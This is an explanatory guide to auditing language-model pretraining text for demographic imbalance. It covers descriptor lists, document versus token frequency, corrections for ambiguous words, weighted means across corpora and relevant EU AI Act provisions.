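# Auditing Training Text for Demographic Imbalance: Term Counts, Weighted Means and Standard Deviations

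## What an audit of training text for demographic imbalance measures

A large language model first learns to predict how passages continue in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Later training on smaller, more selective material turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. An audit for demographic imbalance measures how often terms for different groups of people appear in the pretraining corpus. The auditor lists terms such as "elderly", "Buddhist" and "she", searches for them by computer, and compares the counts. Some auditors count before training, while the text can still be changed. Others count afterwards, hoping to explain why a finished model treats some groups worse than others.

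*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes one such corpus in detail. The corpus contains about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text in 4.4 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, make up 3.7 billion of the documents. The rest are Reddit posts, program code, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and about 56,000 books.

Auditors usually report document frequency, the share of documents in which a term occurs at least once. A document is whatever the corpus stores as one item, so it may be a short web page or a whole novel. The average book in Dolma has about 107,000 tokens and the average encyclopedia article about 700, based on totals from Soldaini and colleagues. A book that mentions Buddhists on every page adds as much to the count as an article that mentions them once.

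Auditors sort their terms by demographic axis, a dimension along which people fall into groups, such as age or religion. A descriptor is a word or phrase that names a group on an axis, such as "elderly" on the age axis. Anti-discrimination law has influenced how many axes auditors choose to use. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) use nine in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*. Seven have wide legal protection: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, and religion. The law protects the other two, socioeconomic status and physical appearance, only in some places and contexts.

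In *LLAMA 2*, the report on a family of models from Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) counted terms in the training text to be open about its contents and to find the roots of any bias in the models' output, which would help in deciding what to correct later. They suggest that if fewer documents contain "she" than "he", a model has less material from which to learn the contexts of "she" and may then produce "he" more often. A count can establish that fewer documents contain "she", but only tests of the model can show whether its output has the same imbalance.

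### Three meanings of "bias in the data"

Counting terms measures only how often a group is mentioned in training text. Bias can mean that a group is rarely mentioned, but also that the text disparages the group or that few of its members helped write it. A corpus can easily have one of these problems without the others. For example, a corpus full of news reports about terrorism may mention Muslims in a great many documents but portray them badly, and Muslims may have written almost none of it.

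Majumdar and colleagues study what text says about a group, and define social bias as hateful, toxic or stereotypical content aimed at an identity. Two sentences from their test data show why a word search cannot detect this bias. One objects that people take every black person for a criminal, and is labelled "unbiased". The other asserts that Arabs are rich, and is labelled as racial bias. A term count records one mention of a group in each, so it cannot distinguish them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, which covers the test sets researchers use to check models. They measure how well a set represents different groups separately from the stereotypes that get into it.

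Authorship is harder to measure because web pages seldom record their writers' age or religion. Researchers have to infer these traits. Majumdar and colleagues cite earlier studies that did so, but their own labels cover only the people a text targets. An article on Sikh history adds one document to the count for "Sikh" whether or not a Sikh wrote it.

### The ROBBIE study

*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) includes an unusually full set of counts in a shorter section on root cause analysis. Most of the study concerns models rather than text. The ten authors, who worked at Meta, ran six sets of test prompts on five families of language models and tried three remedies for biased output.

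Esiobu and colleagues wanted to see whether the frequencies of demographic terms correspond to known demographic biases, and to compare the corpora with one another. Term counts are enough to compare corpora, but linking them to bias also requires measurements of a model, preferably one trained on the same text. The models in their comparison were not trained on that text.

The audit covers four English corpora that developers commonly use in training mixes. The last column below gives the share of documents containing "he", "him", "his" or "himself", divided by the share containing "she", "her", "hers" or "herself".

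| Corpus | Kind of text | Documents | Share of all documents | He-to-she ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, cleaned and without duplicates | Web pages | 641,934,446 | 96.5% | 1.80 |
| OpenWebText2 | Web pages | 16,636,626 | 2.5% | 2.22 |
| Wikipedia (English) | Encyclopedia articles | 5,862,377 | 0.9% | 2.75 |
| HackerNews | Technology news and discussion | 816,171 | 0.1% | 3.78 |

Male pronouns lead in every dataset, but their lead is twice as large in HackerNews as in Common Crawl. Esiobu and colleagues suggest that the HackerNews figure may reflect gender patterns in the fields the site covers. That may well be right, but the count cannot show whether the cause is who writes there or whom they write about.

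The study leaves out papers, publications and multilingual data, and its four corpora don't include a collection of books or program code. The ROBBIE counts therefore describe the English web and Wikipedia, which make up much but not all of the text developers use to train models. In Dolma, for example, code makes up about 13% of the tokens and scientific papers about 2%. Other languages would have needed their own term lists, since a search for "elderly" misses its French equivalents.

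Measuring imbalance also needs a standard for comparison. It would be odd to expect English text to mention every religion equally, and a standard based on population shares requires choosing a population. Esiobu and colleagues find that "christian" is the most common religious descriptor and note that this matches the largest religious group in the United States. Readers in India might choose another standard. Writers also tend to leave majority traits unstated. Esiobu and colleagues point out that a straight man is usually just "the man", so a low count for "straight" does not mean that straight people are missing from the text.

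### Who has published such counts

Developers first audited training text by counting pronouns. The 2022 report on PaLM, a Google language model, gave the share of its training text that contained each set of pronouns: 41% for "they" and its forms, 30% for "he" and 14% for "she", as repeated in ROBBIE, a paper by Esiobu and colleagues. In July 2023 Touvron and colleagues did the same for Llama 2, where the share for "he" was about 1.8 times the share for "she". They also counted identity terms from HolisticBias, a published list of descriptors. Seven of ROBBIE's ten authors had also co-written the Llama 2 report. ROBBIE uses PaLM's pronoun lists and describes pronoun frequency as "quickly becoming a standard proxy metric for gender bias".

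Other early audits looked at content instead. Majumdar and colleagues report that in 2021 Luccioni and Viviano searched a sample of Common Crawl for sexual and hateful material. The same year, Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a cleaned web corpus, and linked its sentiment toward racial groups to biased answers from a question-answering model.

The chip maker NVIDIA (2026), for example, reports on a selection of its datasets in the model card (the fact sheet published with a model) for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026. Some of these datasets are question-and-answer sets rather than pretraining text. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 99% of samples do not explicitly mention classes such as age, gender or ethnicity. In the two document collections, "male" appears more often than "female", and "White" accounts for 43–44% of the mentions of ethnicity.

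Cards for other Nemotron models show how much the results depend on the kind of text. NVIDIA found no such mention in over 85% of samples from a group of sources including Common Crawl, CC-News and Wikimedia. In financial data from US company filings, it found an explicit mention of gender in only 0.9% of samples.

The August figures come from 3,000 samples per dataset, for a model pretrained on more than 20 trillion tokens. That is enough samples for broad classes such as gender, but too few for rare descriptors. In the ROBBIE corpora, "transgender" occurs in 0.30% of documents. At that rate, 3,000 samples would include about nine such documents, and chance alone could easily make it six or twelve.

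Outsiders can check a count only if they have the text. Touvron and colleagues published their counts without the corpus, so nobody outside Meta can redo them. Soldaini and colleagues found that withholding training data was normal in 2024. The makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had not disclosed even the size of their corpora, and the makers of the most powerful open models, among them Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen, had released the models but not the data.

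An auditor who wants to compare counts with a model's behaviour needs one of the few models whose training data is public. Pythia is an older example, trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Soldaini and colleagues also mention Amber, K2 and MAP-Neo, and the Allen Institute for AI trains its OLMo models on Dolma. NVIDIA released the final training data with its August 2026 model, although access to the code, mathematics and multilingual parts requires approval.

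Auditors can also count terms without having a particular model in mind. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), a study of the filters that developers apply to web text, matched terms for gender and nationality in 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl.

### What the law requires

Majumdar and colleagues list policy initiatives in China, Singapore, Brazil and the European Union that stress assessing data for bias. The European rule, Article 10 of the AI Act, applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Paragraph 3 adds that the data must be "sufficiently representative" and have appropriate statistical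 properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Providers may combine data sets to meet this standard.

So the Act's benchmark is the people whom the system will affect. The Act does not require term counts, though a provider could offer them as evidence on representation. They would not complete the examination, because discrimination can also come from what the text associates with a group. The article also has no separate rule for a pretraining corpus that someone else assembled, which is usually what a firm has when it builds on a language model it bought.

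As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

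Since August 2025, the rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have required developers to publish a summary of their training content. In one such summary, NVIDIA describes its web crawlers, what they collected and over what period. Entries like this show where the data came from, but not which groups of people it mentions.

The Omnibus also added Article 4a. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, as an exception, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The exception also extends to providers and deployers of other systems and models. It probably matters most for audits of authorship, which require information about individual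 writers, whereas counting documents that contain "Buddhist" does not.

An audit by term counts goes through these steps:

1. Choose the demographic axes and the descriptors for each.
2. Count the documents in each corpus that contain each descriptor.
3. Combine the corpora into one figure per descriptor, with a weight for each corpus.
4. Measure how unevenly the descriptors on an axis occur.
5. Read a sample of the matches to see what the terms refer to, and check what filtering has removed.
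6. Compare the result with the behaviour of a model, if possible one that learned from the same text.

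## Choosing the terms and counting the documents that contain them

An auditor can find only the groups on the search list. ROBBIE and the Llama 2 report both used HolisticBias, which Smith, Hall and colleagues at Meta had described in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022). They had compiled it to test language models with sentences such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother" rather than to audit training text, so they collected as many ways of describing a person as they could.

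### How the HolisticBias list came about

The first version of the list has 594 terms on 13 axes. Smith and colleagues first brainstormed terms for each axis. They then looked at each term's 50 nearest neighbours in word embeddings, numerical representations that place words with similar uses close together. They took synonyms and antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Finally, they asked people from the groups the terms describe to comment on the list and add to it. More than two dozen took part, including experts on racial justice and on preferred language about disability, and members of Black, Latinx, LGBTQ+, and Asian American and Pacific Islander communities.

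One of the 13 axes consists of eight supposed nonsense words, such as "blicket", which Smith and colleagues used to see how models handle unfamiliar terms. Auditors should leave this axis out because it names no group and because two of the words, "tannin" and "doff", are real English words.

Other choices that made sense for prompts can distort a count. To keep the list short, Smith and colleagues included only nationalities with relatively large immigrant populations in the United States. Besides "American", the axis covers China, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Guatemala, India, Mexico, the Philippines, South Korea and Vietnam. An auditor who uses this list will not count mentions of Germans, Nigerians or Brazilians. In the Llama 2 report, the five most frequent nationalities are American, Indian, Chinese, Korean and Mexican, but that ranking includes only the nationalities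 on the list.

Smith and colleagues also left out slurs, reasoning that blocklists could catch them, so a count with this list misses some of the most hostile mentions of a group. They kept dated terms such as "handicapped" because people still use them. The religion axis has a different problem because it includes "religious" and "spiritual", which do not name a particular faith but rank second and third in ROBBIE's table for religion.

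The list also changes, since Smith and colleagues invite additions. Esiobu and colleagues used version 1.1 for ROBBIE, and their results include "stud", "lgbt" and "arab", none of which is in the 2022 list. Two audits that cite HolisticBias may therefore have searched for different words.

Pronoun lists are much shorter. Esiobu and colleagues used lists from Google's PaLM report. The lists for "he" and "she" have four words each, and the list for "they" has seven: they, them, their, theirs, theirself, themself and themselves. Counts from the "they" list are a poor guide to how often a text mentions non-binary people, because "they" usually refers to several people or to things. Soldaini and colleagues note that Google later published figures for both pronouns and identity terms in its PaLM 2 report.

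### From a document to a count

For the pronouns, Esiobu and colleagues processed each document as follows:

1. They cleaned the text. Their description is "remove regex", which presumably means deleting strings that match certain patterns, such as web links. They do not list the patterns.
2. They changed all letters to lower case, so that "She" at the start of a sentence matches "she".
3. They tokenized the text with NLTK, a software library for language processing. This splits it into words and punctuation marks, so "she's" becomes "she" and "'s".
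4. They compared the tokens with each list. If a document contained any word on a list, they marked it once for that list.

The published percentage is the number of marked documents divided by the total number of documents. The third step is necessary because a plain search for "he" would also find "the", "she" and "there". Many writers capitalize "Black" when they mean people, and the second step removes that clue by changing the text to lower case.

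A document can count toward several lists. A news story with both "he" and "she" adds one document to each total, so the percentages do not have to add up to 100.

Esiobu and colleagues checked whether each descriptor appeared at least once in a document. They counted every descriptor separately, so a document with both "male" and "female" adds to both figures.

### Document frequency and token frequency

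These percentages are document frequencies. Some auditors instead use token frequency, which is the number of times a term occurs divided by the number of tokens in the corpus. The two measures can rank the same terms in opposite orders. For example, a corpus might contain four web pages of 500 tokens each and one book of 98,000 tokens, for 100,000 in all. Three of the web pages mention "Buddhist" once each, and the book, a history of Methodism, uses "Methodist" 200 times.

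| Term | Documents with the term | Document frequency | Occurrences | Token frequency (per 10,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 3 of 5 | 60% | 3 | 0.3 |
| Methodist | 1 of 5 | 20% | 200 | 20 |

"Buddhist" is three times as common as "Methodist" by document frequency, but "Methodist" is about 67 times as common as "Buddhist" by token frequency. Token frequency is closer to how much training a model gets on a word, because a model learns from every token. Document frequency is a better guide to how widely writers use the word, and no single document can dominate it.

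Document frequency also depends on document length. Suppose that "Sikh" makes up one token in every 10,000, scattered at random. A page of 500 tokens then has about a 5% chance of containing it, and a page of 5,000 tokens about a 39% chance. A corpus of longer pages could therefore seem to have far more to do with Sikhs than a corpus of shorter ones, even if the word is equally common in both. Real words cluster in documents on their own topic, so the effect is usually weaker than in this example.

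Document length also affects ratios. Almost every very long document contains both "he" and "she", so the ratio of documents containing "he" to documents containing "she" approaches 1 as documents get longer, even if "he" occurs twice as often.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), a study of a medical language model, uses token frequency, the number of times a word occurs per 10,000 tokens of the clinical notes on each demographic group. This makes groups with more text comparable to groups with less.

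Smith and colleagues used a third measure when they examined the training text of BlenderBot 2.0, a Meta chatbot. They divided the total uses of each term by the number of training examples. For the pretraining data, they used a random sample of 10 million examples. An example that uses a term ten times adds ten to the total, so the result is not a share of examples and is not comparable with ROBBIE's percentages.

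### What the pronoun counts found

The he-to-she ratios in ROBBIE come from these document frequencies:

| Corpus | She | He | They |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.58% | 47.86% | 71.04% |
| OpenWebText2 | 23.63% | 52.53% | 65.19% |
| Wikipedia (English) | 14.37% | 39.45% | 33.90% |
| HackerNews | 7.23% | 27.33% | 59.87% |

Wikipedia is the only corpus in which "he" and its forms are more common than "they" and its forms. Esiobu and colleagues suggest that this is because encyclopedia articles usually refer to specific people, most of whom have binary pronouns.

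About 171 million Common Crawl documents (26.58%) contain a female pronoun, so a model trained on them would have plenty of examples of how to use "she". If the imbalance affects the model's output, the more likely reason is that "he" is the better guess when the context leaves the gender open.

### Why "female" is more common than "male"

The descriptor "female" appears in more documents than "male" in every dataset except HackerNews, which reverses the pattern for pronouns. In Common Crawl, "female" appears in 3.49% of documents and "male" in 2.70%. On Wikipedia the figures are 3.75% and 2.50%, although male pronouns appear there in 2.75 times as many documents as female ones. On HackerNews, "female" appears in 0.94% of documents and "male" in 1.05%. The Llama 2 paper reports the same contrast between pronouns and descriptors.

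Both teams attribute it to the habit of leaving majority traits unstated, which linguists call markedness. For example, writers call a woman "a female engineer" but a man just "an engineer". Esiobu and colleagues connect this to Simone de Beauvoir's 1949 argument that people treat the male as the default.

Suppose that, of 1,000 articles about engineers, 900 are about men and 100 are about women. If writers use the word "male" in 9 of the articles about men (1%) and "female" in 20 of those about women (20%), an auditor would find "female" in more than twice as many articles as "male", even though the collection has nine times as many articles about men.

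The document frequency of a descriptor depends on how often writers mention members of the group and how often they name the trait when mentioning them. A high count may mean that the group gets a lot of attention or that writers find it remarkable, and auditors cannot tell which without reading some of the text.

Sexual orientation is probably the clearest case. For the model tests in ROBBIE, Esiobu and colleagues extracted almost 200,000 prompts, mostly sentences from online comments, and labelled the identities they mention. The label "homosexual, gay or lesbian" applies to 11,854 prompts and "heterosexual" to 1,294. They had picked sentences that contain words from lists of toxic and bias-related terms, which may have widened the gap. Even so, the commenters are very unlikely to have discussed nine times as many gay people as straight people.

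This problem affects pronouns less, because writers in English have to choose a pronoun for almost anyone they mention more than once, whether or not they find the person's gender remarkable. Pronouns are therefore a better measure than descriptors of the genders of the people in a text. Race, religion and age have no equivalent, so auditors have to rely on descriptors for them.

### Words with other meanings

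Many descriptors also have meanings unrelated to people. In Smith and colleagues' prompts, a noun such as "grandmother" next to the descriptor makes clear that it describes a person. In a corpus, "white" may describe a wall and "pan" may refer to cookware.

Esiobu and colleagues kept such words and warned readers about them. "White" (8.71% of documents over the four corpora) and "black" (7.76%) are the most common terms in their race table, and they suspect that both often refer to colours. "Old" is the most common term in the age table at 14.49%, no doubt partly because of phrases such as "ten years old" and "the old version". Of the corpora, HackerNews has the lowest share of documents containing "elderly" but the highest share containing "mature" (1.45%), presumably because the site's users discuss mature software.

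Smith and colleagues encountered the same problem when they examined BlenderBot's replies. They found that few words were both very common in its pretraining text and likely to draw a confused reply. Those few included "pan", "ace" and "poly", which appeared often in the text, but perhaps seldom as names for a sexual orientation or a kind of relationship.

Other auditors removed the words. The Llama 2 team took "straight", "white" and "black", among others, out of its lists of the most frequent terms. Wang and Levy (2024) counted HolisticBias terms in *BeanCounter*, a corpus of more than 159 billion tokens that they built from documents companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. After reading examples, they dropped "straight", "white", "Black", "bi", "pan", "ace" and "poly", but kept "Christian", although it is also a first name.

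Their results suggest that the list of ambiguous words depends on the corpus. "Feminine" and "masculine" each appear in about 6.6% of the filings, far more than "female" (2.5%) or "male" (2.1%). Companies are unlikely to discuss femininity that much, and in almost exactly as many filings as masculinity. The words probably come from a standard contract clause saying that words in the masculine gender include the feminine.

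"European" appears in about 41% of the filings, but in a company filing the word more often describes a market, a subsidiary or a law than a person. Wang and Levy, however, take its high frequency as a sign that the text over-represents Western identities.

If an audit deletes "black" from its term list, it loses every document in which the word does refer to Black people, and these may well outnumber the documents that contain "african-american" (0.42% in ROBBIE). Keeping the word inflates the group's figure. It also inflates the standard deviation of the whole axis, because a few ambiguous words are much more common than the rest.

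### Correcting a count by reading a sample

Auditors can instead estimate how many documents use the word to describe a person. They draw a random sample of the documents that contain the word, read the matches in each, and record whether at least one describes a person. Multiplying the document frequency by the share of sampled documents with such a match gives a corrected figure.

The word "black" appears in 7.73% of Common Crawl documents. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor reads 400 of those documents and finds that 120 (30%) use the word to describe people. The corrected document frequency would be 7.73% × 0.30, or about 2.3%.

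The sample might have been a lucky or unlucky one, so the estimate needs a margin of error. With p for the share and n for the sample size, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.045

The true share therefore probably lies between 25.5% and 34.5%, and the corrected document frequency between about 2.0% and 2.7%. With a sample of 100 documents, the 4.5-point margin on the share would be about twice as wide. The auditor would have to read 1,600 documents to cut the 4.5-point margin in half.

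Now suppose that only 60 of 400 documents containing "white", or 15%, use it to refer to people. "White" appears in 8.66% of Common Crawl documents, so its corrected figure is about 1.3%, with a range of 1.0% to 1.6%. "White" was ahead of "black" in the original count but is now clearly behind, so correction can change the order of the terms as well as their percentages.

Each corpus needs its own sample, because "black" may mean a colour more often on a technology site than in a newspaper. Having a second person label some of the same documents also helps, because the margin of error covers only chance variation in the sample, not mistakes in reading, and some cases, such as "black music" or "white suburbs", are hard to decide.

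Reading a sample of the matching documents can reveal only false hits. To find what the search missed, the auditor also has to read documents without a match. This takes a lot of reading for a rare group, since most of those documents will have nothing to do with it.

### Spelling variants, phrases and other languages

Missed mentions often come from small differences in word form. HolisticBias consists mostly of adjectives, so a search for the exact word "muslim" misses a page where only the plural noun "Muslims" appears.

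Abbreviations also have variants. In Common Crawl, 0.34% of documents contain "lgbt" and 0.18% contain "lgbtq". The share that contains at least one of them could range from 0.34%, if every document with "lgbtq" also has "lgbt", to 0.52%, if none does. Auditors who want a single figure should group the variants in one list and count a document once if it contains any of them, as Esiobu and colleagues did with pronouns.

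Phrases can be miscounted because a tokenizer splits them up. NLTK keeps "african-american" as one token but splits "african american" into two. A program that looks at single tokens will count the second spelling under "african" and miss it under "african-american". Esiobu and colleagues do not explain how they matched phrases. In their BlenderBot count, Smith and colleagues left out every descriptor of more than one word, which removed most of the disability axis, including terms such as "hard of hearing" and "with a cochlear implant".

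Wang and Levy searched for terms with and without hyphens and capitals, and for the full forms of abbreviations, such as "Assigned-Female-At-Birth" for "AFAB". When they later sorted sentences by descriptor to measure toxicity, they assigned each sentence to the longest descriptor in it. A sentence about Latin American banks therefore belongs to "Latin American", not "Latin" or "American". The rule works less well for a sentence that names two separate groups, because the sentence counts only toward the group with the longer name.

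Software can suggest variants, but someone has to check them. To label their prompts, Esiobu and colleagues used a program to find words similar to each identity label. For "muslim" it found the useful variants "muslims" and "islamic". For "christian" it also found "christiansand", an old spelling of a Norwegian city's name, and for "physical disability" it found "ability".

An English list is hard to translate. For *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023) translated 118 of the descriptors into 50 languages. They had professional linguists translate whole sentences, because word order and grammar differ too much between languages to insert translated words into a fixed pattern. They dropped some terms, such as "Cuban-American", which is specific to the United States, and "affianced", which is rare.

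Many languages also have more than one form of each descriptor. In Spanish, "alcoholic" is "alcohólico" for a man and "alcohólica" for a woman, so an auditor who searches only for the dictionary form will miss the feminine one. For 15 of the 50 languages, including Chinese, Finnish and Turkish, Costa-jussà and colleagues needed only one version of each sentence.

Pronoun counts are even harder to transfer. Finnish has a single word, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so a he-to-she ratio can't be calculated. Spanish usually omits the subject pronoun. Thai has a first-person pronoun that only men use but none that only women use.

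### Percentages of a part and percentages of the whole

A correct count can still mislead readers who mistake what the percentage refers to. The figure for "female" is 50.0% in the Llama 2 report and 3.51% in ROBBIE, so a reader might wrongly conclude that Llama 2's training text mentioned women 14 times as often.

The two figures have different denominators. The Llama 2 auditors first gave the share of all documents that mention any term on the gender and sex axis, which is 5.91%. The 50.0% is a share of those documents only. As a share of all documents, it is 0.500 × 5.91%, or about 2.96%, a little less than in ROBBIE. Wang and Levy used the same nested layout for their filings and for C4, the cleaned web corpus they counted for comparison.

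| Text | Documents that mention the gender and sex axis | Share of these with "female" | Share of all documents with "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 training text | 5.91% | 50.0% | 2.96% |
| C4 | 12.9% | 58.1% | 7.5% |
| Company filings (BeanCounter) | 9.84% | 25.01% | 2.46% |
| Four corpora in ROBBIE | not given | not given | 3.51% |

The pronoun figures for Llama 2 have the same problem, but it is harder to spot. The report gives 28.45% for "she" and its forms, slightly more than the 26.58% that Esiobu and colleagues found in Common Crawl. But it also gives 86.38% for "they", which cannot be a share of all documents because only 75.23% of documents contain any of the three kinds of pronoun. Multiplying the figures by 75.23% converts them to shares of all documents. The results are about 21% for "she", 38% for "he" and 65% for "they", all lower than in Common Crawl. The he-to-she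 ratio stays the same.

Nested shares also depend on which other words are on the axis. "Gay" appears in 14.8% of the documents on the sexual orientation axis in Llama 2's text and 54.8% in C4. The difference is much smaller as a share of all documents, at 0.99% and 1.4%. The shares for the five terms in the Llama 2 table add up to 30.2%, so at least 69.8% of the documents on that axis contain none of them. The auditors apparently removed "straight" from the list of top terms but left it in the total for the axis, while Wang and Levy removed it from both.

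Even after the conversion, "female" appears in 7.5% of C4 documents but 3.49% of the Common Crawl documents in ROBBIE, although C4 also comes from Common Crawl. "Asian" (4.67% against 1.59%) and "Christian" (about 8% against 3.35%) are also more common in C4. The two corpora went through different filters, and their documents may differ in length. The matching rules may also differ. For instance, one program may have counted "Christians" as a match for "Christian" while the other did not. To find the cause, someone would have to run the same program over both corpora.

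## Combining several corpora with a weighted mean

An auditor who has counted "female" in four corpora has four percentages. Averaging them gives one figure for the training text as a whole, but the result depends on the weight given to each corpus. Esiobu and colleagues weighted each corpus by its number of documents, which is the natural choice for document frequencies because it gives the same answer as pooling all the documents and counting once.

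### The document-weighted mean

Let n be the number of documents in a corpus and f the document frequency of the term there. For four corpora, the document-weighted mean is

(n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + n₃f₃ + n₄f₄) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)

Since n × f is the number of documents with the term, m, the formula becomes

(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)

If each corpus is weighted by its number of documents, the weighted mean is the total number of matching documents divided by the total number of documents, which is the document frequency in the pooled text.

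With ROBBIE's figures for "female", the calculation looks like this:

| Corpus | Documents | Weight | Frequency of "female" | Documents with "female" (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerNews | 816,171 | 0.12% | 0.94% | 0.01 |
| Common Crawl | 641,934,446 | 96.50% | 3.49% | 22.40 |
| OpenWebText2 | 16,636,626 | 2.50% | 2.69% | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 5,862,377 | 0.88% | 3.75% | 0.22 |
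| All four | 665,249,620 | 100% | 3.47% | 23.08 |

The mean of 3.47% is nearly the same as the Common Crawl figure, since Common Crawl has 96.5% of the weight. Even if every Wikipedia article contained "female", the mean would rise only to about 4.3%. (The published table gives 3.51% for "female" instead of 3.47%. The last part of this section deals with that difference.)

A plain average of the four percentages is 2.72%. This is much lower than the weighted mean because HackerNews, where "female" is rare, gets a quarter of the weight. In the plain average, one HackerNews document counts as much as almost 790 Common Crawl documents.

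### Which weights to use

Neither 3.47% nor 2.72% is wrong. They answer different questions, and so do two other common choices of weight:

| Weight for each corpus | Question that the mean answers |
|---|---|
| Number of documents | What share of all the documents contain the term? |
| Equal | How common is the term in a typical corpus? |
| Number of tokens | How common is the term in a typical corpus, if larger bodies of text count for more? |
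| Mixing weights | How common is the term in the sources as the model drew on them in training? |

Equal weights suit an auditor who wants to compare kinds of writing, such as encyclopedias and discussion sites, without letting the largest corpus dominate the mean. They describe a training set badly unless the developers used the same amount of text from each source. The mean also depends on how the auditor divides the text. Splitting Common Crawl into two corpora would give its web pages twice the weight of any other corpus.

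The choice of weights can change which group's term is more common. When the ROBBIE corpora are weighted by number of documents, "african-american" (0.42%) is more common than "hispanic" (0.38%). With equal weights, "hispanic" is more common (0.40% versus 0.32%), mostly because it appears in 0.79% of Wikipedia articles.

The average he-to-she ratio depends on how it is calculated. Pooling the documents gives 1.82, averaging the pronoun percentages with equal weights and then dividing gives 2.33, and averaging the four published ratios gives 2.64. Auditors who report an "average ratio" should therefore specify the method they used.

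Token weights give a corpus of long documents more influence than document weights do. The shares below, which come from the totals Soldaini and colleagues published for Dolma, show how far the two weightings can differ.

| Source in Dolma | Share of documents | Share of tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 85.5% | 81.0% | 660 |
| Reddit posts | 8.6% | 2.9% | 240 |
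| Program code | 4.8% | 13.4% | 1,960 |
| Scientific papers | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1,800 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 0.14% | 0.14% | 690 |
| Books | 0.001% | 0.2% | 107,000 |

Reddit's share of the documents is three times its share of the tokens. Books make up about 150 times as large a share of the tokens as of the documents, but they remain a tiny part of the corpus. With equal weights, each of the six sources would count for 16.7%.

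Even the ranking of individual websites can depend on whether we count documents or tokens. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) counted the web addresses in several corpora both ways. In C4, the New York Times supplies the most pages, but Google's patent site apparently supplies the most tokens, no doubt because patents are long.

To pool frequencies from several corpora, an auditor has to weight each corpus's frequency by its denominator, which is the number of documents for document frequencies and the number of tokens for token frequencies. An auditor can therefore get a term's pooled token frequency by averaging the corpora's token frequencies, weighted by tokens. Weighting document frequencies by tokens gives neither that figure nor the share of all documents that contain the term.

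### How a source's share changes in a real model

Developers rarely train on their sources in proportion to size. They may leave out most of a web crawl and train on an encyclopedia several times. The mixing weights record these decisions, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its fully open models.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on one such family of models, describes an initial collection of about 9 trillion tokens, including 972 billion from 101 million academic PDFs. The final pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, including 805 billion from 83.8 million PDFs. The developers cut the PDF tokens by a smaller proportion than the rest of the collection, so the PDFs' share of the tokens rose.

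To find the PDFs' share of the documents, an auditor can use a rule from another open model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, set their mixing weights as shares of tokens, but their software picks one document at a time. It therefore has to pick documents from each source in proportion to

share of tokens ÷ average tokens per document

Without the division, a source with long documents would supply too many tokens.

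The PDFs in Olmo 3 average about 9,600 tokens. For the other documents, a reasonable guess is the average length of the web pages in the Allen Institute's earlier dataset for the second stage of training OLMo 2. *Diffract* (2026), a study of how models adapt to new subjects, reprints that dataset's totals, which give about 1,240 tokens per web page. Dividing each group's percentage of tokens by its average length gives 13.6 ÷ 9,600 = 0.0014 for PDFs and 86.4 ÷ 1,240 = 0.0697 for everything else, so PDFs are about 2% of the documents.

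| Weighting | Share of academic PDFs in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|
| Tokens in the original collection | Roughly a tenth |
| Tokens in the training mix | 13.6% |
| Documents in the training mix (estimate) | About 2% |

Suppose that "female" appears in 40% of the PDFs, which are long and often medical, and in 3.5% of the other documents. With the same text and counts, the document-weighted mean could be 4.2% and the token-weighted mean 8.5%, about twice as high.

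Sources with short documents get more weight when an audit weights by documents instead of tokens. The OLMo 2 dataset in *Diffract* includes FLAN, a collection of tasks with instructions, whose items average about 300 tokens. FLAN makes up 2.0% of the tokens but 8.1% of the documents, so weighting by documents would give the wording of these tasks about four times as much influence.

A model trained in stages may need more than one set of weights. The Olmo 3 developers trained on a main mix, then on a second mix of 100 billion tokens that adds material on mathematics, code and following instructions, and then on a third that contains long documents. An auditor can combine the three stages by weighting them by token count, but should also report them separately, because the main mix is so much larger than the other two that the combined mean would mostly reflect it.

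### Repeated passes

A source should count once for each complete pass, or epoch, that the model makes through it during training. A source of 10 billion tokens used for four epochs contributes 40 billion tokens to training, and each of its documents counts four times.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) has tables laid out this way, listing each source's original tokens, number of epochs, resulting tokens and share of the training phase. Some sources have zero epochs because the developers considered them but left them out, so an auditor who downloaded everything on the list would count text that the model was never trained on. The developers also warn that the token counts are approximate, since they come from each dataset's description page and may be based on different tokenizers.

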